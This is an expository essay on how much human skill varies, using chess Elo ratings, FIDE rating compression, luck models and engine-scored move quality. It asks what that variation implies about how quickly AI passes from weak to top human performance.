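# How Much Human Performance Varies in Skilled Domains, and What That Says About AI Crossing the Human Range

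## The claim that human ability spans a narrow range, and how range is measured

People who practise the same skill differ in how well they do it. Psychologists have studied these differences by timing people at laboratory tasks, economists by comparing what workers produce and earn, and sociologists of science by counting papers and citations. The differences also interest people who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that has just caught up with a weak human performer should soon overtake a strong one if the gap between them is small. If the gap is large, the machine could spend years in between, good enough to be useful but still easy for an expert to beat.

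The *human range* on a task is the distance between low and top human performance in a stated population. The *crossing time* is the calendar time machines took to go from a stated low human level to a stated top human level on that task. People who call the human range narrow usually do so because they expect short crossing times, and much of the disagreement is about whether a narrow range implies a short crossing time.

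### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The first shows the everyday view, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second shows the scale Yudkowsky prefers for thinking about AI. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line extends far to the right, towards minds that so far exist only in science fiction. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

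Yudkowsky justifies the drawing by anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, so he considers the distance between them tiny "in the space of brain designs". This argument is weak as it stands, because mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the same reasoning would place Einstein next to the mouse.

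Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a better argument from evolutionary biology. Imagine an adaptation that needs ten genes to work, each carried by half the population. If the genes are independent, only one individual in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) has all ten, so natural selection barely favors them. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all of it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence tests pick up "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", and that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

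The ten-gene argument limits how far designs can differ within a species. Yudkowsky turns to the speed of AI progress in another passage of the chapter, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes. He imagines an "AI arrow" creeping steadily up the scale, past mice and chimpanzees, while people go on calling the machines dumb because they cannot hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. Then the arrow crosses "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in a month or so. The machine does not speed up in this story, but observers see a jump because they had stretched the human part of the scale and compressed everything below it.

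The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted both the passage and the drawing in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how little the system responds to that effort). Bostrom uses Yudkowsky's passage to warn against overestimating recalcitrance. People who see every subhuman machine as simply dumb will miss the progress among such machines, and so will think improvement harder than it is. In the drawing's caption, Bostrom also predicts that building a machine with the village idiot's general intelligence will almost certainly take longer than making that machine much smarter than any human. In the 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom says it will take many years of hard work to reach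 the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee and more still to reach the village idiot. After that, "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," a line of Bostrom's that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*.

Bostrom has other reasons to expect a quick passage. A machine at human level could get more hardware or read a library in weeks, and neither depends on how much human ability varies. So the transition could be fast even if the narrow-range claim is false.

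### The reply, and a caution that cuts both ways

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, answered the claim in *The range of human intelligence*, arguing that the human range looks large relative to the space below it, at least on tasks that people care about. For most tasks, people range from completely unable to world champion. Even among those who can do a task, the best are often many times better than the mediocre. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, and a round of the Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast. In the board games that AI Impacts looked at, machines took decades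 to get from low to top human level.

This evidence is more suggestive than solid. AI Impacts notes that its tenfold figure for programmers is disputed, that it has only impressions for sales, crafts and writing, and that the large multiples may come from learning or non-cognitive skills instead of general ability. Its reply disputes the spacing on the left of Yudkowsky's scale but doesn't address the long empty line to the right of Einstein, which represents the room above the best human.

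The more important argument on the AI Impacts page is that human variation by itself tells us very little about the pace of AI, because people would vary a good deal whether intelligence were easy or hard to engineer. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains this with an analogy. Suppose your yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which cannot yet match the slowest of them. Reaching two miles an hour would not mean that your car will soon be fast, because a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. Mending the tank takes an afternoon because the slow car already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one, while yours contains none of it.

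Brains may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different loads of them at any time. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the width of that variation depends on the balance between mutation and selection, not on how hard it is to design a better mind. The smartest humans would then be less damaged copies of the common design, and fast AI progress would not follow from Yudkowsky's ten-gene argument even if all its premises were true.

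Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a live one, yet AI passed the level of dead humans long ago without quickly reaching the level of live ones. A commenter on the post objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is surely what matters. Grace accepted the difference but replied that it supports the argument, because two brains can have similar structures and still differ in whatever matters for performance.

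The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the leading AI system is by definition the best anyone has built, and it would be odd for a heavily funded field to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Grace was assuming that developers had already made the easy improvements. Bostrom's points about extra hardware and unread libraries are reasons to doubt that, and the size of the human range doesn't show which view is right.

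The caution applies to AI Impacts as much as to Yudkowsky. If wide variation would turn up regardless, a wide human range is not much evidence for slow AI progress either. The history of actual machines is better evidence, though AI Impacts grants that it would be weaker if future systems improved by a different route, such as redesigning themselves.

### What "narrow" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "narrow" to mean different things. The word can refer to at least three claims. It can mean that the best performer is only slightly better than the median one, so the *ratio* between them is small. It can mean that the human range is a small *share* of the distance from zero, or from some animal's level, to the best human. Or it can refer to *crossing time*, meaning that machines need little time or effort to cross the human range.

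A made-up example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose the median person sorts 10 cards a minute and the best person sorts 11. The ratio is 1.1, and the gap between them is about 9 percent of the distance from zero to the best. If a trained chimpanzee sorts 9 cards a minute, the ratio stays the same, but the gap is half of the distance from the chimpanzee to the best human. A machine that improves by only a tenth of a card per minute each year would take ten years to cross that gap. On another task, the median person might produce 1 item an hour and the best 100. That range is wide by ratio and by share, yet a machine whose output doubles every month would cross it in less than seven months.

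Yudkowsky's argument from brain anatomy concerns the share of a scale that the human range occupies, and his scale is one of designs, not performance. The AI arrow concerns how long AI takes to cross the human range. Most of the human evidence that AI Impacts collected consists of ratios. Converting a ratio or a share into a crossing time requires knowing how fast machines move along the scale, which can't be learned from measuring people.

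Measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range also requires defining where that range starts and ends. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), complains that arguments about passing "human level" rarely specify whether they mean average intelligence or that of the smartest human ever. The choice can determine whether a crossing looks fast or slow. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites the board game Go as a case where machines struggled to compete with people, then quickly surpassed them after catching up. That is right if we count from when programs matched the best players. But AI Impacts, which has since collected case studies of several such crossings, estimated that machines took around 25 years to cover most of the range starting from beginner level.

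Share is harder to define for intelligence as a whole, because it requires a single scale on which mice, people and machines all have a place. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that such a scale exists. They point out that building one would require listing all the kinds of task, weighting them, scoring each mind on each and combining the scores. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another set, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. Bostrom says in a note that the one-dimensional drawing is only a simplification and that a profile of many abilities would serve as well. But the distance between two profiles still depends on the weights, so if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "Einstein is close to the village idiot" isn't definitely true or false until someone picks them. The problem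 mostly goes away for single tasks, such as running a mile or playing Go, and nearly all the data are about single tasks.

### Scales and measures of spread

Even on a single task, "twice as good" is meaningful only on some scales. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales of measurement into four levels, and the upper two matter most for skill. A *ratio scale*, such as seconds or items produced, has a true zero, so someone who makes 20 items makes twice as many as someone who makes 10. An *interval scale* has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. On the Celsius scale, for example, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 degrees. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the two temperatures are 293 and 283, less than 4 percent apart.

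Elo ratings, which chess organisations estimate from game results, have an arbitrary zero, like Celsius temperatures. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any predicted result, so a rating of 2,800 doesn't mean a player is three and a half times as good as one rated 800. IQ has the same limitation because test makers set its average at 100 by convention, so we can't use IQ scores to work out how many times cleverer Einstein was than anyone else.

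Ratios can also mislead when a scale has a true zero. Putnam scores have one, so the ratio between an entrant with 100 points and the third of the field with none is infinite. But scoring zero on a very hard exam does not mean having no mathematical ability, and an easier exam given to the same people would produce a modest ratio.

The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation* (SD), which expresses how far individual values typically lie from the average. If five workers assemble 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 items an hour, their mean is 10. The SD is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean, or 1.4 items. Dividing the SD by the mean gives the *coefficient of variation*, here 14 percent, which studies of work output call SDp. It has no unit, so one can use it to compare the spread in assembling with that in selling or typing. The *top-to-median ratio* divides the best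 performance, or a stated high percentile, by the median. Here it is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2.

Five other workers might make 1, 2, 4, 8 and 35 items. Their mean is also 10, but the SD is 12.7, the coefficient of variation is 127 percent, and the top-to-median ratio is nearly 9.

Both the coefficient of variation and the top-to-median ratio need a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero. Days that average 20 degrees Celsius with an SD of 5 have a coefficient of variation of 25 percent. In Fahrenheit, the same days average 68 with an SD of 9, so the coefficient falls to 13 percent even though the weather is the same. A coefficient of variation for Elo ratings or IQ would be equally meaningless.

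### Three shapes of distribution

How far the best person stands from the middle also depends on the shape of the distribution. A *normal distribution* is the symmetrical bell curve, which tends to arise when many small influences add up. A *lognormal distribution* is skewed to the right, and the logarithms of its values form a bell curve. It tends to arise when influences multiply. If one worker is 25 percent better than another at each of a job's five steps, and the advantages multiply, the better worker gets about three times as much done (1.25 to the fifth power). Small differences in component skills can therefore produce a large difference in output, and when two people disagree about whether humans are "basically alike", one may be considering the skills and the other the output.

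In a *power law*, or Pareto distribution, multiplying the level of performance by a fixed factor always divides the number of people above that level by another fixed factor. The upper tail falls off so slowly that a few people can account for a large share of the total.

The table compares three invented populations. In the normal one, the standard deviation is 20 percent of the mean. In the lognormal one, performance doubles with each standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. In the power-law one, a quarter as many people exceed any given level of performance as exceed half that level.

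| Shape | 1-in-100 person, relative to median | 1-in-1,000 person | 1-in-1,000,000 person | Share of total output from the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| Lognormal | 5 | 8.5 | 27 | 5% |
| Power law | 7 | 22 | 707 | 10% |

Under the bell curve, the best performer in a hundred and the best in a million score about the same, but under the power law their scores differ a hundredfold. A top-to-median ratio from the power law is therefore close to useless without the size of the group it came from. The SD also fails for this particular power law, because its theoretical value is infinite and in real samples it tends to keep growing as researchers add people.

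### Whose performance counts

All these measures depend on which group of people is included. For chess, the group could be all adults (including those who do not know the rules), everyone who has ever tried the game, regular players, or professionals. The median adult and the median professional differ so much in skill that a top-to-median comparison for one group is almost no guide to the other.

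Including every human makes the range absurdly wide. Bostrom observes in a note that human intelligence goes down to about zero if one counts patients in a permanent vegetative state, in which case the spread within the species may exceed the distance from any human to a superintelligence. Bostrom therefore restricts the claim to normally functioning adults. That is sensible, but it means the range is narrow partly because of where one sets the lower limit.

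Comparing people across a broad population also mixes ability with practice. Barnett points out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for several hours a day since the age of five, while Barnett has spent almost no time playing. A fairer test of talent would compare Carlsen with people who have practiced as much. Barnett guesses that people with equal background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and that the wide variation is in competence, the skill a person has built up by a given date. Barnett says experiments could test this but reports none.

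The distinction also matters for machines. By Barnett's figures, the Go program AlphaGo needed 100 million games to match the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. AlphaGo reached the top of the human range in strength of play, but it needed about 2,000 times as many games as Lee to get there.

Narrow populations have the opposite fault, because selection into a field hides part of the range. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, and a profession admits only people who score above 130, roughly the top 2 percent. Those admitted have a mean of about 136 and an SD of only about 5. Someone who studied only that profession might conclude that humans barely differ in this ability, when the entrance requirement had removed two thirds of the spread. AI Impacts similarly notes that its tenfold differences among scientists come from people who were already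 good enough to become scientists.

The top of the range depends on how many people try. If talent for a game follows the lognormal curve in the table, the one-in-a-million player is about three times as good as the one-in-a-thousand player, so a game with only a thousand players will tend to have a much weaker champion than one with a million. A machine that beats the champion of the smaller game has passed the best person who tried it, but may still be well short of what the best human could do.

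## Contest results: what chess ratings say about the gap

Few skills have better records of who beats whom than chess. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) publishes ratings every month, using a method that the physicist Arpad Elo developed in the 1950s. An *Elo rating* is a number estimated from game results, such that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. That prediction is the *expected score*, which counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a player rated *d* points above an opponent,

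expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equal players each have an expected score of 50 percent. With a 200-point advantage, 10^(−0.5) is 0.32, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.32, or 76 percent. With a 400-point advantage, it is 1/1.1, or 91 percent. The ratio between the two players' expected scores is 10^(d/400), where d is the rating difference, so it grows tenfold with every 400 points. It is about 3 to 1 at 200 points, 10 to 1 at 400 and 100,000 to 1 at 2,000.

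The human range in chess is roughly 2,000 points, if we start from a beginner at about 800. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, at 2804 in December 2026, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. By the formula, the beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 100,000 games. This would be hard to test, because that many games would take 27 years at ten a day, and the beginner would probably improve in that time.

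FIDE infers a gap that wide from a chain of games between players who are closer together. Beginners play club players, club players play masters and masters play Carlsen, which puts all their ratings on one scale. After each game, FIDE adds K × (actual score − expected score) to a player's rating. The multiplier K is 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for established players and 10 for the elite (Thimons 2025, *Tidy Tuesday*). A player rated 1600 with a K of 20 who beats someone rated 1800 gains 15 points, because the expected score was 0.24.

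The chain works only if the score ratios multiply. If A outscores B by 3 to 1, and B outscores C by 3 to 1, then A should outscore C by 9 to 1. Real games may not follow this rule. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck, points out that in some games A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No set of ratings could describe those three players correctly.

In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, describes 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The favorites scored 96.5 percent. By the rating formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 575 points, although every pair was rated more than 600 points apart. FIDE's table of expected scores, which departs slightly from the formula at wide gaps, gives the favorite 100 percent at 750 points.

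### How the ratings are spread

Thimons analyzed the ratings of 203,191 players from FIDE's September 2025 list. The median rating is 1713, half of the players are rated between 1563 and 1884, and the standard deviation is about 225. Carlsen was then rated 2839, nearly five standard deviations above the mean. If ratings followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than one player in a million would be rated that high. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would outscore the median player by about 650 to 1.

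Grandmasters, who make up fewer than one in 150 of these players, have much more similar ratings, with the middle half falling within 141 points of each other. This is another case where looking only at a selected group hides most of the range.

Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, puts the full rating list at around 560,000 players in July 2026, with 35 of them above 2700. Only 15 people have ever exceeded 2800, and Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014, is still the record.

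FIDE sets the minimum rating for its list. The first list had 555 players, and men needed at least 2205 points to appear on it. When Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972, the men's ratings covered only 580 points. FIDE began lowering the minimum in 1993 and eventually reached 1000, when the list covered more than 1,800 points. The range tripled mainly because FIDE admitted weaker players. The list still leaves out the many casual players who never enter a FIDE tournament.

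The top of the list is less arbitrary, and its shape bears on whether a few people stand far above everyone else. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, fitted a curve to the 15,424 active players rated 2100 or higher. In this model, the number of players at rating *x* falls off in proportion to

exp(−((x − 2100)/θ)^(1/a)),

where θ sets the width and *a* sets the shape of the tail. An *a* of 0.5 gives the tail of a bell curve (a Gaussian). An *a* of 1 gives an exponential tail, in which each further 100 points removes the same fraction of the remaining players. Hjort estimated 0.69 for men and 0.61 for women, so both tails lie between Gaussian and exponential. Hjort also tried a Pareto distribution and a bell curve cut off at 2100, and neither fitted well.

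There may be fewer players at the very top than Hjort's curve predicts. With the estimates for men, the curve predicts about 65 men rated above 2700, nearly twice as many players as Howard counted above that rating half a year later.

Whether such a tail counts as heavy depends on the scale. Ratings are logarithmic, so adding 400 points multiplies the score ratio by ten. Converting ratings into score ratios against a fixed opponent would turn a bell curve into a lognormal distribution and an exponential tail into a power law. Hjort's tail would fall between the two. Players whose ratings are fairly close together can thus have very unequal score ratios.

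### A stretched scale

All of this assumes that the listed rating gaps are accurate, but for most players they were too wide. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) compared FIDE's table of expected scores with five years of tournament results. Players with a 200-point advantage scored 68 percent instead of the expected 76. Sonas had earlier found 72 percent in *Overall review of the FIDE rating system*, so the discrepancy was growing.

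Wider rating gaps also overstated the difference in results. The table predicts that players rated near 1000 will score 8 percent against players near 1400, but they scored 19 percent, which fits a gap of about 250 points. Players near 2200 scored only as well against players near 1400 as the table predicts for someone rated 1865. Players near 2000 scored like someone rated 1731, so their listed gap of 600 points was worth only about 330.

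Sonas measured the distortion in eight or ten ways and got roughly the same answer each time. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60 percent of the differences in their ratings. Results of games among masters were closer to the table's expected scores.

Errors of this size become large when multiplied over many steps. A player who scores 68 percent outscores the opponent by 2.1 to 1. Ten such steps multiply to about 1,900 to 1, compared with 100,000 to 1 for ten steps at 76 percent, and the implied gap shrinks from 2,000 points to about 1,300. The true gap across the whole human range is probably larger than 1,300 points, because the distortion was milder at the top. Still, a prediction of one point in 100,000 games deserves little weight.

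Some shortfall is unavoidable in any rating system because every rating contains error. Among players with high ratings, more have been lucky than unlucky, so as a group they score a little below what their ratings predict. That wouldn't explain why the shortfall kept growing. Sonas mainly blames the formula for first ratings, which placed many new players, especially children, too low. In an example on Lichess, an online chess site, an adult rated 1900 meets a junior who is rated 400 points lower but plays just as well. FIDE's table predicts a 92 percent score for the adult, who draws instead and loses 8.4 points. The adult is now slightly underrated too and takes points from the next opponent, which spreads the error up the list. Every January from 2010 on, FIDE had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or above, although the number of weaker players on the list grew enormously.

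FIDE corrected the scale in March 2024. Everyone below 2000 received 0.4 × (2000 − rating) extra points, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 and one rated 1000 moved to 1400, which became the new minimum. This narrowed the listed human range by 400 points without any change in how people played. FIDE also began to count two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each first rating, to stop newcomers entering too low. Sonas simulated the changes on games from 2022 and 2023 and found that they would have removed about two thirds of the problem.

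The evidence since then is mixed. *FIDE rating changes*, by a chess coach who writes as vladchess, covered the first seven months and found that ratings were still drifting down, but only mildly. New players were entering at an average of 1571, which, after allowing for the compression, was slightly closer to the floor than before. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, by the same coach, reports that by June 2025 the average rating was falling by about one point a month, FIDE was adding about 3,500 players a month, and players were piling up at exactly 1400.

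The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* uses a different check, comparing ratings with the quality of players' moves. It found some signs of overcorrection in late 2024 but a nearly linear relation by January 2025, although the 1400 floor still looked too high for the weakest players. Neither check directly tests Sonas's original question, whether players with a 200-point advantage now score close to 76 percent.

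### Ratings are relative

Chess ratings have no true zero, so even a perfectly calibrated list cannot show how much of the distance from no skill to perfect play the human range covers. The ratio of 100,000 to 1 compares scores, which do have a true zero, but it describes points won in a particular kind of contest.

Ratings also measure players only against each other. Howard describes Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who in 1997 reached second place on the US rating list with 2789 points. Bloodgood had organized many events among a small pool of weak fellow inmates and gained hundreds of points from them. A writer who looked at the games estimated Bloodgood's real strength at no more than 2300.

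Ordinary isolation has the same effect in a milder form. According to vladchess, an 1800 player from Sri Lanka is typically much stronger than an 1800 player from Denmark, because Sri Lankan players seldom play foreign opponents and their pool contains many underrated juniors. Ratings also wouldn't change if everyone in the world improved equally, so researchers have had to examine the moves to find out whether today's 2700 players are better than those of 1971.

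### How luck shrinks the gap

The number of points between two players also depends on how much chance the game contains. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) model luck by assuming that a coin toss decides the game with some probability, and that otherwise skill decides it by the same kind of formula that Elo uses.

Suppose coin tosses decided half of all chess games. A player with a 200-point advantage would then score 50 percent in those games and 76 percent in the rest, for an average of 63 percent. Under the Elo formula, a 63 percent score corresponds to a gap of only 92 points.

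| Gap in ordinary chess | Expected score | Score if coin tosses decide half the games | Gap implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 63% | 92 |
| 400 | 91% | 70% | 151 |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 75% | 191 |

Everyone plays as well as before, but the gap between the beginner and Carlsen falls from 2,000 points to 191. Chaining ten steps of 92 points each would instead give a gap of 920. The two figures conflict because the Elo formula no longer fits a game with this much luck, so the measured range depends on who plays whom.

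For *Skat and Poker* (2020), economists at Heidelberg University fitted ratings to more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, a German card game. The standard deviation of the ratings was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker or skat. When the economists replaced every other chess game with a coin toss, the standard deviation for chess fell to 45. Since ratings in poker and skat are spread even less than that, they concluded that both games are more than half luck. They consider Go a game of even more skill than chess.

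Poker ratings have a narrow spread because luck affects the result of each game, but players can still differ widely in skill. *Ludometrics* treats skill and luck as separate properties of a game and classes poker as high in both. Tic-tac-toe is low in both, and its spread is narrow because there is little to learn. The Heidelberg team found that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent will be ahead after about a hundred games roughly 75 percent of the time. If we counted each block of a hundred games as a single contest, that would mean a gap of about 190 points, which is more than one standard deviation in chess.

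The length of a contest also affects rating gaps, even in games without dice. A player who wins 60 percent of single games against an opponent, with no draws, is 70 points ahead. The same player wins a best-of-nine match 73 percent of the time, so the gap would be 176 points if ratings were based on such matches. Length may partly explain why Go ranks above chess, since a game of Go often runs to more than 200 moves and small advantages have more time to add up.

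By contrast, faster play narrows the gap, though only slightly in chess. Sonas found that players with a 500-point advantage scored 85 percent in games at the standard speed, 83 percent in rapid chess and 82 percent in blitz, the fastest of the three. In a separate study of online poker, Marco Lambrecht, one of the Heidelberg economists, found that ratings are also closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes. The rules are the same at higher stakes, so the most likely reason for that difference is that weak players avoid those tables. Ratings were more spread out in Omaha poker than in Texas Hold'em.

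Draws can make a large difference in skill look small. If one player wins one game in five against an opponent and draws the rest, the player's score is 60 percent, which means a rating gap of 70 points. If the two replayed every drawn game until somebody won, the stronger player would win every time, and the formula would give an infinite gap.

### Counting levels of skill

The Gammon Press, a backgammon publisher, argues that one can compare the ranges of skill in backgammon and chess, even though no experiment could settle whether backgammon is 80 or 90 percent luck. In 1980, the backgammon champion William Robertie proposed doing this by counting the levels of skill from the worst player to the best. He defined one level as the difference in skill at which the better player wins 70 to 75 percent of the time. More luck means fewer levels, because the better player needs a larger advantage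 in skill to win that often. On the Elo scale, a 73 percent win rate corresponds to a difference of 174 points, so a range of 2,000 points would contain between eleven and twelve levels, and 1,300 points would contain between seven and eight.

Jerdee and Newman object that the distance from worst to best tends to grow as more people join the sample, so they instead count the levels between an average pair of competitors. Their estimates are 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.44 for men's professional tennis. A low figure is expected for Scrabble because players draw letters at random. Jerdee and Newman don't conclude that tennis is a deeper game than chess. Their measure depends on both the game and the people who play it, so a chess tournament restricted to masters would have few levels however deep chess is. They also found that when most matches are fairly even,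 a lot of luck and a small spread of skill produce nearly the same results, so it is often impossible to tell the two apart using records of wins and losses.

Chess results are therefore limited evidence on whether the human range is narrow. Even Sonas's corrected scale has room for several levels of player, each of which would beat the level below about three times in four. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are all about equally good at chess. But it doesn't show that strong players make much better decisions, because a game takes dozens of moves, and a small advantage on each move can add up to an almost certain win.

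## Engine scoring of individual chess moves

A chess engine is a program that searches ahead through the possible moves and gives each one a numerical value. Today's engines play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to score each move a player makes instead of relying on game results. These scores have a true zero, which Elo ratings lack, because a player who always chose the engine's top move would have no errors.

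Engines give values in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A value of +1.00 means the player to move is about as well off as someone with an extra pawn. The engine searches one turn ahead, then two, then three, revising its values as it goes, so each value depends on the engine and the search depth. The error of a move is the value of the best move minus the value of the move played. In an example from *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), a post on a computer science blog, the best move is worth +0.48 and the player's move −0.27, so the error is 0.75 pawns.

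The *average error per move* is the sum of a player's errors divided by the number of moves, where a move that matches the engine's first choice counts as zero. Most errors are small and a few are huge, a pattern that *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) describes as heavily right-skewed. Losing a queen for nothing once in 30 moves adds about 0.3 pawns to the average, so a single game is a poor sample.

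Researchers also leave some moves out. The best-known method of this kind, developed by Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo and Guy Haworth of the University of Reading, skips the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead (*Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, 2011). Lopsided positions distort the average because losing two pawns' worth of value is a serious blunder in a balanced game but hardly matters in a game already won (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, *Computers and chess masters*, 2024).

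Smaller advantages also raise measured error. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that when strong players were a little over half a pawn ahead, their average error was almost double what it was in nearly equal positions. When they were half a pawn behind, it was usually more than double. The likelier explanation is that people judge differences in proportion to how far ahead or behind they are, not that masters play half as well whenever they have a slight advantage.

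Regan and Haworth therefore give less weight to errors made when one side is already ahead. A small change in value at a position worth *z* pawns counts for only 1/(1 + |*z*|) as much as the same change at zero. Adding up these small changes gives a logarithm, so a drop from 0 to −1 counts as ln 2, or 0.69 *scaled pawns*, and a drop from +3 to +2 counts as ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29. The scaling also shrinks the worst blunders. From an equal position, a five-pawn mistake counts only 1.6 times as much as a two-pawn mistake, which is sensible because both probably lose the game. But if weak players make more of the very large mistakes, as seems likely, scaling makes weak and strong players look more alike than raw centipawns would.

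### From errors to a rating

Average error is still not a measure of skill, because it depends on how difficult the games were. A player who chooses quiet positions has fewer chances to make mistakes. Regan and Haworth account for this by using the engine's values for all the reasonable moves in a position, including the ones nobody played.

Their model treats a player as someone who picks moves at random but is more likely to pick good ones. Let δ be the scaled difference in value between the best move and some alternative. The model first computes

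y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

which is 1 if the alternative is as good as the best move and approaches 0 as it gets worse. If the player chooses the best move with probability p₀, the probability of choosing the alternative is p₀^(1/y). The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀.

The parameter *s* is the player's *sensitivity*. Despite the name, a smaller *s* means the player notices smaller differences. The parameter *c* is *consistency*, and a large *c* sharply reduces the chance of a really bad move. Regan and Haworth estimated both from more than 6,000 tournament games in which the two players had nearly the same rating, using the engine Rybka 3 at a search depth of 13. In their smoothed estimates, a player rated 2700 has an *s* of 0.080 and a *c* of 0.513, and a player rated 2200 has an *s* of 0.120 and a *c* of 0.478.

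If a position offers only two moves, a tenth of a scaled pawn apart, then with these parameters the 2700 player chooses the worse move 31 percent of the time and the 2200 player 35 percent. If the moves are half a scaled pawn apart, the figures are 14 and 20 percent. Anyone who watched only a handful of such choices would struggle to tell which player was stronger.

To turn the two parameters into one number, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, sets every player the same exam. He takes the *s* and *c* estimated from a player's own games and computes the average error that someone with those parameters would make on a fixed set of positions, from the world championships of 2005 to 2007. Regan calls it the "Solitaire Set", after magazine columns in which readers guess a master's moves and score points for good guesses. A straight line fitted to players rated from 2200 to 2700 then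 converts the average error into an *intrinsic performance rating*, or IPR:

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error.

Each additional hundredth of a scaled pawn lost per move lowers a player's intrinsic performance rating (IPR) by 154 points, so a precise estimate requires many moves. Bobby Fischer was rated 2785 when he won the world championship in 1972. The 680 moves that Regan scored from the match give an IPR of 2650, with a 95 percent interval from 2434 to 2867.

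Because the IPR does not depend on who won, it can be used to check whether a given rating still represents the same quality of play. Regan and Haworth found that it roughly does. Players rated 2500 lost an average of 0.068 scaled pawns per move in the late 1970s, 0.069 in the early 1990s and 0.071 in the late 2000s. As late as 1981, nobody on the list was rated 2700, so the dozens of players above that level today reflect a real increase in the number of people who play that well.

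The method also works on games played before ratings existed. Regan gives Howard Staunton, a leading player of the 1840s, an IPR of 1940 for all his major matches. The 1858 match between Adolf Anderssen and Paul Morphy, the best players of their day, has an IPR of 2121, with an interval of about 300 points on either side. A machine that could beat every human in 1858 might therefore have been no stronger than a good club player is now. The top of the human range in chess has risen by several hundred points in a century and a half, far too quickly for biological evolution to explain.

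### How small differences add up

On the fixed set of positions, players rated 2700 lose 0.0572 scaled pawns per move and players rated 2200 lose 0.0883. The weaker players' error is 1.54 times as large, a difference of about 0.03 scaled pawns. Yet the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 500 points higher will score 95 percent against the weaker one, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

The two figures are compatible because a game contains many moves. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found an average of 40 moves a side in 4.78 million games, and Regan counts about 30 important decisions per game. Over 30 moves, the 2200 player loses 2.65 scaled pawns and the 2700 player 1.72, a difference of 0.93. If the game began level and the engine's values stayed consistent from move to move, the stronger player would be about one and a half ordinary pawns ahead after the logarithmic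 scaling is undone.

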